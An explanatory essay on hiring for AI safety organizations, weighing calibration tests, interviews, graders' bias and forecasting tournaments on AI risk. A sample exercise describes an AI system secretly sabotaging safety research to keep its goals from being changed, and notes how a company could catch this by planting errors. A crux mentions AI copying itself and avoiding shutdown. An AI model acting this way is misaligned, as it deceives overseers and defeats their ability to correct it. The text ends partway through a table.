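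In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2025) measured all three kinds of overconfidence across different topics, occasions and methods. The tasks included forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles and guessing people's weights, and some participants came back ten months later. Individuals were somewhat consistent across topics and over time. But different ways of measuring overprecision gave inconsistent results for the same person, so a candidate who looked well calibrated in one format might look overconfident in another.

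By contrast, the latest study, *Individual differences in overconfidence* by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), found a "core overconfidence" that is stable over both short and long periods. Lawson and colleagues also acknowledged that any two single measures tend to correlate only modestly.

These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose any two tests of overconfidence have a correlation of 0.2, entirely because both reflect a common core. A single test would then have a correlation of about 0.45 with that core, and the average of ten different tests would have a correlation of about 0.85. Researchers who combine many tests would therefore find a clear trait, while those who compare two tests would see mostly differences. An employer who uses a single quiz would have only the weaker measure of the core. Even a perfect measure of it would miss whatever makes a person overconfident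 about AI in particular.

### Short questions and distant risks

Questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 at most, while a forecast of AI catastrophe may cover the rest of the century. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has pointed to some evidence that forecasting skill carries over between topics, but considered the relationship between short-term and long-term forecasting skill an important open question.

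Forecasting several years ahead seems to be hard even for specialists. Mellers and colleagues describe an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which professionals forecasting political events up to five years away often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. In a more recent tournament, begun in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast risks to humanity. They included experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, who had proven skill on short-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters had no clear advantage over people who knew the subjects well, so an employer would be unwise to treat a high forecasting score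 as a substitute for expertise.

No test of reasonable length can show whether the calibrated believer (40%) or the calibrated doubter (3%) is right about catastrophe. Suppose both mean a catastrophe within 75 years and think the risk is the same every year. The believer would then give a 93% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the doubter 99.6%. A safe decade would be only about 7% more likely if the doubter were right, so it would hardly count against the believer.

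An employer can learn a little more by asking candidates to forecast AI events in the near future. Before the test, each candidate could name an event that their view makes more likely than most people think, and whose outcome will be known within a few months. A dogmatic believer might struggle to name a prediction that could prove wrong. But people who follow AI news closely will do better on such questions however they reason, so the test partly measures familiarity. One surprising year can also make either side of the debate over AI risk look wise.

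Forecasting scores say nothing about seriousness. The indifferent doubter, who regards safety tests as paperwork, could come first in a forecasting tournament.

### Applicants who use AI

An unsupervised forecasting test is no longer a good test of an applicant's own skill, because AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people and an applicant can get a probability from one in seconds.

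In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test for AI forecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and sites where people publish forecasts of real events.

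Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people who worked mostly alone and hardly revised them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Teamwork and revision were two of the strongest predictors of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

Newer contests against people who were still forecasting give much the same result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters at the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals' lead fell from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 points by summer 2026, a gap that could easily be luck. The four best individual forecasters were still people. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports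 that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition in August 2026. De Neufville, who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, had thought a year earlier that the systems weren't close.

Most of these are specialized systems that applicants may not have. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged in November that general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind those systems and would match top human forecasters by the end of the year. An applicant with an ordinary chatbot subscription could therefore outscore nearly every honest competitor on a take-home test. The puzzles in the Forecasting Proficiency Test do not prevent this, because chatbots can also apply Bayes' rule.

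If the questions come from a prediction market, candidates can look like outstanding forecasters without even using AI, by copying the market's price, which works as a probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analyzed 527 ForecastBench entries that had been shown the market's price for each event. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by submitting that price as their forecast, and none did clearly better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. Employers should therefore write their own questions about events that no market covers.

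Supervision stops most of this but makes the test less like the job. The best volunteers in the Good Judgment Project did well by looking for evidence and updating their forecasts when there was news, which candidates can't do in a room without internet access. An employer could give everyone the same few pages of background on each question, then send new information an hour later to see who revises and by how much.

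Another test could allow AI and measure what the candidate adds. Every candidate would see the same AI forecast, change it where they thought it was wrong, and be scored on how much their changes improved or worsened its accuracy. This suits jobs that involve working with AI every day. But most candidates would make small changes, so the test would need a great many questions to distinguish skill from luck.

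### Whether employers score forecasts

In the hiring documents described earlier, none of the ten employers mentions scoring applicants' forecasts, not even Coefficient Giving, which names calibration among its values. Some employers may score forecasts without advertising it, or may give informal credit for a good record on Metaculus.

Employers could most safely use a short, supervised test to screen out very poor forecasters before interviews, with a low pass mark so that few good candidates fail through bad luck. Like the questionnaires, the test would probably add less where an employer already tests reasoning ability.

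An employer could also adapt the updating puzzles to look for myside bias, which ordinary forecasting questions don't isolate. Candidates would solve several puzzles about dull subjects, such as committee votes, and several with the same structure about AI. Half of the AI puzzles would give alarming evidence and half would give reassuring evidence. Someone who updates correctly about committees but too little on reassuring evidence about AI has shown a bias that a questionnaire would miss. Candidates who noticed the pattern could just do the arithmetic, so the employer would have to describe the evidence in words and mix the puzzles in with other tasks.

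## Can interviewers tell good reasoning from agreement?

Nobody can yet check an argument about losing control of AI against what happened, as an employer can with a forecast, so an interviewer has to judge how well the candidate reasoned. At an AI safety organization, the interviewer usually already has a view on the question. If they give higher marks to reasoning that reaches their own conclusion, the employer will still be selecting for agreement, even if it never asks candidates what they believe.

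### Reviewers who read the same methods

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested whether scientists judge a study's methods by its results. He sent a manuscript to 75 guest reviewers for a journal that promoted behaviorist psychology. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them lose interest once the rewards stop. Behaviorists mostly denied that it does.

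Every reviewer read the same introduction and methods. One group saw results that supported the behaviorist view. Another saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that the results contradicted that view. A third group saw no results and rated the manuscript on its question and methods. Sixty-seven reviewers replied, which left 12 to 14 in each group.

| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | Results supported the reviewers' view | Results contradicted it | No results shown |
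|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The first two groups' ratings of identical methods differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. The groups were small, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

The most interesting result came from an accidental error in the manuscript, which said the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Of the reviewers who saw unwelcome results, 71% noticed the error, compared with 25% of those who saw welcome ones. An interviewer who worries about AI could similarly miss a flaw in a worried candidate's argument but notice the same flaw in a skeptical candidate's.

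Two more groups of reviewers read ambiguous results, followed by a discussion that interpreted them either for or against the behaviorist view. Reviewers wanted to reject both versions, and they rated the one that agreed with them no higher. They seem to have reacted to the data rather than to the writer's opinion. A job interview consists largely of opinions, so Mahoney's experiment is better evidence about marking a written work test than about judging a conversation.

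In a larger trial, summarized in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), 210 reviewers for two medical journals received one of two versions of a paper. They found more errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments and scored its methods lower. This supports Mahoney's finding that results affect how closely people check the methods, but these reviewers may just have preferred positive findings, whatever they believed about the treatment. The older experiments may also exaggerate the problem. In describing a preregistered experiment on peer review, one whose plan the researchers had committed to in advance, Discover noted that earlier studies of this kind had generally found larger effects.

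### Experts on both sides of a dispute

People who know the subject well disagree about AI risk, as they do about telepathy. In 1993 the psychologist Jonathan Koehler published two experiments on how beliefs affect judgments of evidence, which MacCoun (1998) discusses in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*. In the first, Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two invented issues, then showed them studies of high or low quality. Participants rated a study more favorably when it agreed with their new belief, especially if the belief was strong.

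The second experiment used people who already disagreed about telepathy. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, and about 74 parapsychologists and 39 skeptics replied. Each evaluated an invented telepathy experiment. Koehler varied its results and the quality of its methods, such as how well it separated the person sending a message from the person receiving it. Both groups rated experiments higher when they agreed with the results. The effect was somewhat stronger among skeptics, but the difference was only marginally significant.

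People who belong to skeptics' organizations presumably value careful thinking, but that didn't protect them. Scientific training may not protect people either. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found that prior beliefs influenced judgments of invented studies, particularly among the scientists.

Koehler's second experiment is probably the closest in subject matter to AI safety hiring, because it involved two camps in a long-running dispute. But the judges answered by mail and never met the researcher. Only about a third replied, and those who did may have cared more about the dispute than those who didn't.

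Interviewers who write down their reasons can still be biased. MacCoun describes a 1979 experiment in which 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. When a comparison between states favored deterrence, a supporter praised the researchers for choosing the states carefully. When the same design produced the opposite result, another supporter complained about "too many flaws in the picking of the states". Either comment would look like a fair reason on an interviewer's score sheet.

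MacCoun, like Stanovich and Toplak, accepts that prior beliefs can sometimes justify this unequal treatment. An interviewer who is confident that AI is dangerous might treat a candidate's doubt as a sign of a mistake, but should then be able to find the mistake. An employer that counts agreement at all should score it separately and openly, so that it doesn't also raise the score for reasoning.

### How much belief affects the marks for an argument

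*Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu et al., 2024) compared how agreement and argument quality affect people's ratings of arguments. In the study, 152 Americans reported how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal. Each person then rated one 75-word argument about each claim on a six-point scale. Some arguments were good, some contradicted themselves halfway through, and some relied on a famous person's endorsement.

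Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than self-contradictory ones and 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority. Agreement changed the rating by about 1.95 points from one end of the seven-point belief scale to the other. These estimates imply that someone two steps from neutral would rate an argument for their own side about 1.3 points higher than an equally good one against it. That person would probably rate a self-contradictory argument for their own side above a good argument for the other.

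*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments by two of the same researchers. In the first, belief had roughly three times the effect of argument quality. In the second, it made no difference whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments, so keeping interviewers from discussing AI risk beforehand probably wouldn't help much. In the third, the self-contradictory arguments for the left and the right used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. People still preferred the version that concluded in favor of their side.

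These raters were online volunteers with no training, no scoring guide and no stake in being fair. A professional interviewer who has to work with the person they choose might do better. But they would also be meeting the candidate, whose likability could sway them, and they couldn't reread the candidate's argument.

### Interviewers who favor people like themselves

A candidate can seem familiar to an interviewer for reasons other than agreement about AI. Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite professional service firms and observed a hiring committee. Employers wanted competent candidates who also resembled them in their leisure pursuits, experiences and way of presenting themselves, and they often gave this resemblance more weight than productivity. Interviewers were also more excited about candidates similar to themselves, which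 made them more likely to argue for those candidates when the committee met.

Vague instructions seem to have encouraged interviewers to favor people like themselves. Rivera told Fortune (*Now hiring wanted someone just like me*, 2012) that firms often asked interviewers to find intelligent people who communicated well, without explaining how to judge those qualities. Interviewers therefore used themselves as the standard. An AI safety organization gives the same kind of instruction if it tells its staff only to look for "good epistemics" (sound habits of forming beliefs). Its interviewers may reward candidates who give probabilities in conversation and have read the same blogs they have.

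Unlike the experiments on reviewers, Rivera's study looked at actual hiring, but it didn't randomly vary anything about the candidates. It also concerned hobbies and manners more than opinions. A shared view of AI risk is still likely to have a similar effect, since people who work on the subject often build much of their social life around it.

### What interviews can predict

Employers can make interviews more consistent by asking every candidate the same questions and scoring the answers against a set standard. Researchers call this a structured interview. In an unstructured one, the interviewer decides what to ask as the conversation develops. Anthropic's culture interview falls somewhere in between, because its questions are suggested but not fully scripted.

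*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that hiring tests are useful but predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. Employees vary less than the applicants they were chosen from, which makes a test look weaker than it is. Earlier researchers had corrected for this, but they took the size of the correction from studies of applicants and also applied it to studies of existing employees, where it was usually much too large.

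The correlations in the table come from a later article by the same team, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The last column assumes, as before, that the employer hires the top tenth of applicants and that scores are normally distributed.

| Method | Correlation with job performance | About one workplace in ten is below | Average hire's percentile for performance |
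|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 77th |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 | 76th |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 72nd |
| Situational judgment test | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.13 | 68th |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 63rd |

Structured interviews predict job performance best on average, but their accuracy varies a lot between workplaces. Work samples are less accurate on average but more consistent. An employer could sensibly use both.

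These correlations are for performance in jobs of all kinds, so they don't show that a structured interview can detect open-mindedness. In the experiment by Meagher and colleagues, strangers who worked together briefly couldn't agree on who was intellectually humble. A correlation with performance could even hide a bias towards agreement. If interviewers prefer candidates who share their view of AI risk, and managers later give those employees better reviews for the same reason, the interview will appear to predict performance.

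Unstructured interviews can also make a decision worse. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked students to predict other students' semester grade averages. The participants had background information, including past grades, on everyone, and they also interviewed some of the people. Their predictions were less accurate for those they had interviewed, because the conversation distracted them from the more useful background information.

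In one version of the experiment, the interviewees used a random system to choose their answers, and the interviewers still formed confident impressions of them. In a later study, people said they would rather have a random interview than none. The interviewers were students predicting grades, and a trained interviewer with good questions should do better. But a conversation about AI risk gives an interviewer even more freedom to find a pattern in whatever the candidate says.

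Dana and colleagues recommended against using unstructured interviews for screening decisions. An employer that keeps them could decide in advance how much the work test and the interview will each count, and record the work-test score before anyone meets the candidate.

### What candidates did and what they say they would do

An interviewer can test how seriously a candidate takes safety by asking about past conduct or posing a hypothetical question. For example, the interviewer might say, "Tell me about a time you delayed or stopped work because it might have harmed someone," or ask what the candidate would do after finding an unexplained fault a week before a product's release.

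The hypothetical question gives every candidate the same problem and works even for people who have never had to make such a decision. But the indifferent doubter, who regards safety tests as paperwork, can easily say, "I'd tell my manager and postpone the release." The answer shows that the candidate knows what a responsible person would do.

Situational judgment tests, the written version of hypothetical questions, offer some indirect evidence. Some ask for the best response to a problem, and others ask what the candidate would do. Sackett and colleagues report a correlation of 0.26 with job performance for both kinds, so asking people to predict their own behavior apparently predicts performance no better than asking whether they know the right answer.

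A question about past conduct is harder to answer well if the candidate hasn't done anything relevant. Sackett and colleagues found that measures built around the behavior a job requires, including questions that begin "tell me about a time when", tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits. This is a reason to prefer such questions, but the researchers didn't directly compare past and hypothetical questions in interviews, and overall performance isn't the same as seriousness about safety.

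Candidates can still invent a story or exaggerate their part in a real one. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants have a true example, and half of the other 40 make one up. If the interviewer believes every story, 80 people pass and a quarter of them are lying. If calls to former colleagues expose half of the made-up stories, 70 pass and 14% of them are lying. The calls would also show whether the candidate took the risk of objecting or only agreed with someone who did.

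Interviewers should score the candidate's judgment, not how dramatic the story is. A laboratory technician who repeated a day's work because one label looked wrong may be more serious than a manager who tells a good story about canceling a product launch. Interviewers should also ask about a time when the candidate considered stopping and decided the risk was acceptable, because someone who objects to every risk isn't weighing possible harms any better than someone who never objects.

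Questions about past conduct favor people with experience. Sackett and colleagues couldn't tell from existing research whether structured interviews work equally well for inexperienced applicants. An employer could observe a recent graduate's conduct directly by assigning a tedious safety checklist that takes about four hours, paying for three, and asking for a report at the end. A serious candidate would say which checks were unfinished. The indifferent doubter might mark every check as done, or behave perfectly for one afternoon because someone was watching.

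### Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruiting round

Few employers have had as much time to observe candidates as Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had in 2018. Muehlhauser describes the process in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*. After a résumé screen, applicants took three paid work tests from home and had an interview. Open Philanthropy then invited 17 people to a paid three-month trial, and 12 took part. It hired four people after the trial and a fifth based only on outstanding work tests.

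The hiring team had trouble choosing among more than a hundred applicants who had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the mission. In most cases, the team didn't feel it had a good idea of whether someone suited the job until about two months into the trial. If an employer needs two months of daily work to judge a researcher, an hour-long interview is unlikely to reveal how that person handles evidence against a strongly held belief. However, the work was unusually hard to judge because it was new and poorly defined, and the team was assessing fit for the whole job, not just reasoning.

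Muehlhauser also acknowledged that the work tests varied considerably in how fair and informative they were. Open Philanthropy borrowed some from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years. These seemed fairer and more reliable but less relevant to the job. A new test, which simulated evaluating a grant, was more relevant but may have "unduly rewarded past familiarity with particular ideas".

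A test that rewards familiarity can favor people from the employer's own circle. Of the 58 applicants who did best on Open Philanthropy's work tests, 90% had heard about the job from several sources within its existing networks, and none came through outreach to strangers. This doesn't show that the tests were unfair, because those networks may have contained many able people. To find out, Open Philanthropy would have needed to compare that 90% with the share of all applicants who came through the same networks.

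Open Philanthropy marked work tests blind, which should have stopped graders from favoring people they knew. But blind marking doesn't hide a candidate's opinions. Mahoney's reviewers didn't know who had written the manuscript, and they still rated it higher when its results supported their own views.

### Stating the other side's case

In an ideological Turing test, people who disagree with the candidate do part of the judging. *The Ideological Turing Test*, by Brand, Brady and Stafford, is the best source on how this works in practice. They asked 600 people in Britain, 100 from each side of the debates over Brexit, Covid vaccines and veganism, to give three reasons for their own position and three for the opposite one. Another 1,200 people, who didn't know who had written what, rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons.

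An argument passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they typically agreed with their own side's arguments. About 54% of attempts passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. People who said they often read about the subject or discussed it with opponents did no better.

Passing was only weakly related to respect for opponents. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, under one scoring method, 70% of those who passed denied that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. But non-vegans were lukewarm about arguments on either side, which made it hard for vegans to pass under that method. When Brand and colleagues instead compared each attempt with what people who held the view had written, the figures were 58% and 56%.

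The test may also be too easy to pass. In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they supported a party, and half of them were pretending. Another 746 people, offered a bonus of up to $4 for correct guesses, tried to identify the pretenders. They did no better than chance, even when judging supposed members of their own party. Committed partisans were as good at pretending as moderates.

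The result also weakens the case for screening candidates for what they believe, because it shows how easily people can fake a belief in writing. The readers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, so an interviewer who feels sure they can spot an insincere candidate may be wrong.

One reader of that study objected that a proper Turing test needs conversation, so that judges can ask why the writer believes something. Follow-up questions would probably make the test harder, particularly on AI risk, where most people haven't heard both sides all their lives. They would also make the results depend more on how familiar candidates are with the debate. An employer could reduce that problem by giving all candidates the same background reading.

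Brand and colleagues doubt that open-mindedness is a stable trait that people show on every subject, and suggest it depends on a person's experience with a particular dispute. This gives an AI safety employer another reason to ask about AI itself. The employer should also treat the test as a minimum requirement, since passing it doesn't show that a candidate would ever change their mind.

### A sample exercise

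The following exercise combines several of these ideas. It takes 90 minutes, under supervision. Everyone first reads the same two pages about an invented company that uses an AI system to help with its safety research. The threat model is that the system secretly weakens this research to prevent the company from changing its goals. Candidates then do five things:

1. Set out the steps that would have to happen for the threat model to come true.
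2. Make the best case that it will.
3. Make the best case that it won't.
4. Name one possible finding that would raise their estimate and one that would lower it, and say how much more likely each finding would be if the threat model were right than if it were wrong, or the reverse.
5. Write their own probability on a separate sheet, which the graders don't see.

A good argument for the threat model might be that training rewards whatever looks right to the people checking, so the system could learn to appear cooperative, and the company would rely on it for work too complicated to check in full. A good argument against it might be that many copies of the system would have to keep up the deception without making a mistake, while the company could plant errors to see whether the copies report them.

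The fourth task asks for a ratio because an answer stated in probabilities would reveal the candidate's view. If someone wrote "this would bring me down from 40% to 25%", the grader would know they were a believer. Suppose the candidate instead names a two-year trial in which the system reports planted errors just as often when it seems to be unobserved, and judges this result twice as likely if the threat model is wrong. Bayes' rule then halves the odds in favor of the threat model. Someone who starts at 40% goes from odds of 2:3 to 1:3, which is a probability of 25%. Someone who starts at 3% goes to about 1.5%. A believer and a doubter who are both well calibrated can therefore write the same answer.

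Graders use this scoring guide:

| What they score | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the threat model | Names the danger without explaining it | Leaves out a step that matters | Includes every step the harm requires |
| Case for | Supporters would reject it | Supporters would recognize it but could do better | Supporters would use it themselves |
| Case against | Doubters would reject it | Doubters would recognize it but could do better | Doubters would use it themselves |
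| Findings that would change the estimate | None, or none that anyone could observe | Vague, or in one direction only | Specific, in both directions, with sensible ratios |

The grader doubles the lower of the scores for the two cases instead of adding them together. A candidate who argues one side very well and the other badly therefore gets 0 for this part rather than 2, regardless of which side they argue better. The maximum total is 8, and the employer might require at least 6 with no zeros.

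The two calibrated candidates should do well. A well-read dogmatic believer could get full marks on the first three rows and, if honest, would lose points only on the last, by admitting that nothing could lower their estimate. But they could instead make up a finding that sounds reasonable.

To check for this, someone other than the graders could later ask the candidate for a new probability, assuming the finding has been confirmed. A candidate who gave the threat model a 95% chance of being right, and called the finding twice as likely if it is wrong, should fall to about 90%. If the answer is still 95%, the interviewer can ask why, since the candidate may have a good reason, such as a flaw in the finding that they noticed later. A candidate who knows Bayes' rule could calculate the expected answer without believing it, so this step would catch only some dogmatic people.

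The indifferent doubter could get full marks, because the exercise doesn't test seriousness. The employer would need the questions about past conduct for that.

### Checking the graders

The scoring guide alone won't make graders fair. Mahoney's reviewers had the journal's written criteria, but their ratings of the methods agreed at only 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They had expected 0.69. Agreement on whether to publish was 0.30. Criteria probably need to describe what earns each point, as the guide above does, and graders should practice on the same few answers and discuss where they differ.

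Averaging the scores of several graders reduces the effect of random disagreement. If one grader's scores have a reliability of 0.30, the average of three graders has a reliability of about 0.56, and the average of five about 0.68. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the graders share. If each of them takes a point off for doubting AI risk, a doubter's average score will be a point too low, however many graders there are. An organization whose staff mostly agree should therefore find at least one outside grader who disagrees with them, and have that person score the case for their own side.

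Graders may also guess a candidate's view from the tone. After scoring each essay, they could write down whether they think the candidate is a believer or a doubter. If their guesses are right much more often than chance, the exercise isn't hiding the candidates' conclusions well enough.

An employer could test for bias by repeating Mahoney's experiment on its own graders. It would make copies of one essay and add a closing sentence that puts the risk at 40% in half of them and at 3% in the other half. Any consistent difference in the scores for reasoning would come from the conclusion. Detecting an effect as large as Mahoney's would take about 26 graders for each version. Most AI safety organizations have fewer than that, so several would need to run the test together. Alternatively, a smaller group of graders could each score many different essays, with the closing sentences assigned at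 random.

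## Do careful reasoners reach the same conclusions about AI risk?

If careful reasoners all reached the same view of AI risk, an employer would hire much the same people whether it screened for reasoning or for that view. The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to testing whether they do, by having superforecasters and people who study AI risk work on the same questions for months.

### The 2022 tournament

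The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. The recruiting notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants first made forecasts alone and then argued about them in teams. They could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well.

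The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so it used reciprocal scoring, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute. For forecasts about years after 2030, each person also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer they came. This gives people a reason to learn how the other side thinks, but it rewards them for matching the group's forecasts, which may be wrong.

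| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 human survivors. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. An employer that required an estimate of at least 3% would have rejected at least half of the 88 superforecasters who answered.

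Estimates of AI risk depend nearly as much on how the disaster is defined as on who gives them. If an employer required applicants to put the risk at 10% or more, the median AI expert would pass if asked about the death of a tenth of humanity but fail if asked about extinction. The calibrated doubter among the four invented applicants says 3%, the same as the median AI expert's estimate for extinction.

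The wording of the question can also affect estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Job applicants who have never put a number on the risk may respond more like the public.

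Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. But the tournament was a fairly weak test of persuasion. In the comments on the announcement, one participant recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users and waiting more than a week for feedback. Another had wanted to set up calls because written threads seemed unsuited to such complicated subjects. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

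The experts also weren't a representative sample of people who know about these dangers. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the groups may therefore partly reflect which experts were willing to spend months forecasting existential risks.

Hadshar reports that when the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, each group gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI one. The allocations were hypothetical, but people who put the risk at 0.38% and still give AI the largest share are much closer to the calibrated doubter than to the indifferent one.

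Different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried participants

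The institute then tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

The team chose 11 skeptics from the tournament who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and had given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. It also recruited 11 people it expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and some were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Several people in this group also had strong forecasting records, so the two sides differed less in skill than the word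 "superforecaster" suggests.

The skeptics began by reading essays and other material that made the case for concern. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarized that person's view, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The answers were usually expected by 2030. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

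At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

Even that small change mostly didn't come from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the six went from 60% to 30%, partly because of this shift in public attitudes. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

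The team chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap isn't evidence of how often careful reasoners disagree in general. How little their estimates moved is more informative, but the skeptics were still below 1% after months of argument in the tournament, so they were probably harder to persuade than the average superforecaster.

### What they still disagreed about

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
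|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The severe harms in the third row include extinction, the loss of half the population, and a large fall in human wellbeing. The two groups gave almost the same probability that such harms would occur within a thousand years. The skeptics thought the risk was spread over the whole period, while the concerned group thought most of it fell before 2100. An interviewer who asked "Could AI go terribly wrong?" would therefore get much the same answer from both groups.

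The skeptics and the concerned group differed over how quickly AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues traced some of this disagreement to the groups' general outlooks. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps, which the skeptics thought were of little use in forecasting.

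The world usually changes slowly, and many large mammals have died out. Both starting points are true, so choosing between them is partly a matter of judgment. An interviewer could find out whether a candidate knows and has considered both facts, but not how much weight each deserves.

Both groups could say what would change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics would worry more if the group found such abilities, and the concerned participants would worry less if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides, which was 22.7 percentage points, by about 1.2 points.

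They illustrate what a fairly informative crux looks like with these figures:

| | Estimate now | If the crux happens (20% chance) | If it doesn't (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| A skeptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

Each person's current estimate is the average of their two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. For the concerned participant, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. Both people would revise their estimates sensibly whatever happened, but they would probably still be far apart.

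Many of the skeptics also considered their own low estimates alarming. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. An employer that screened for conclusions would reject both, although their views on what to do about AI may be close to its staff's.

### What AI progress has shown since

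Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025, but their accuracy differed on the ones about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
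|---|---|---|
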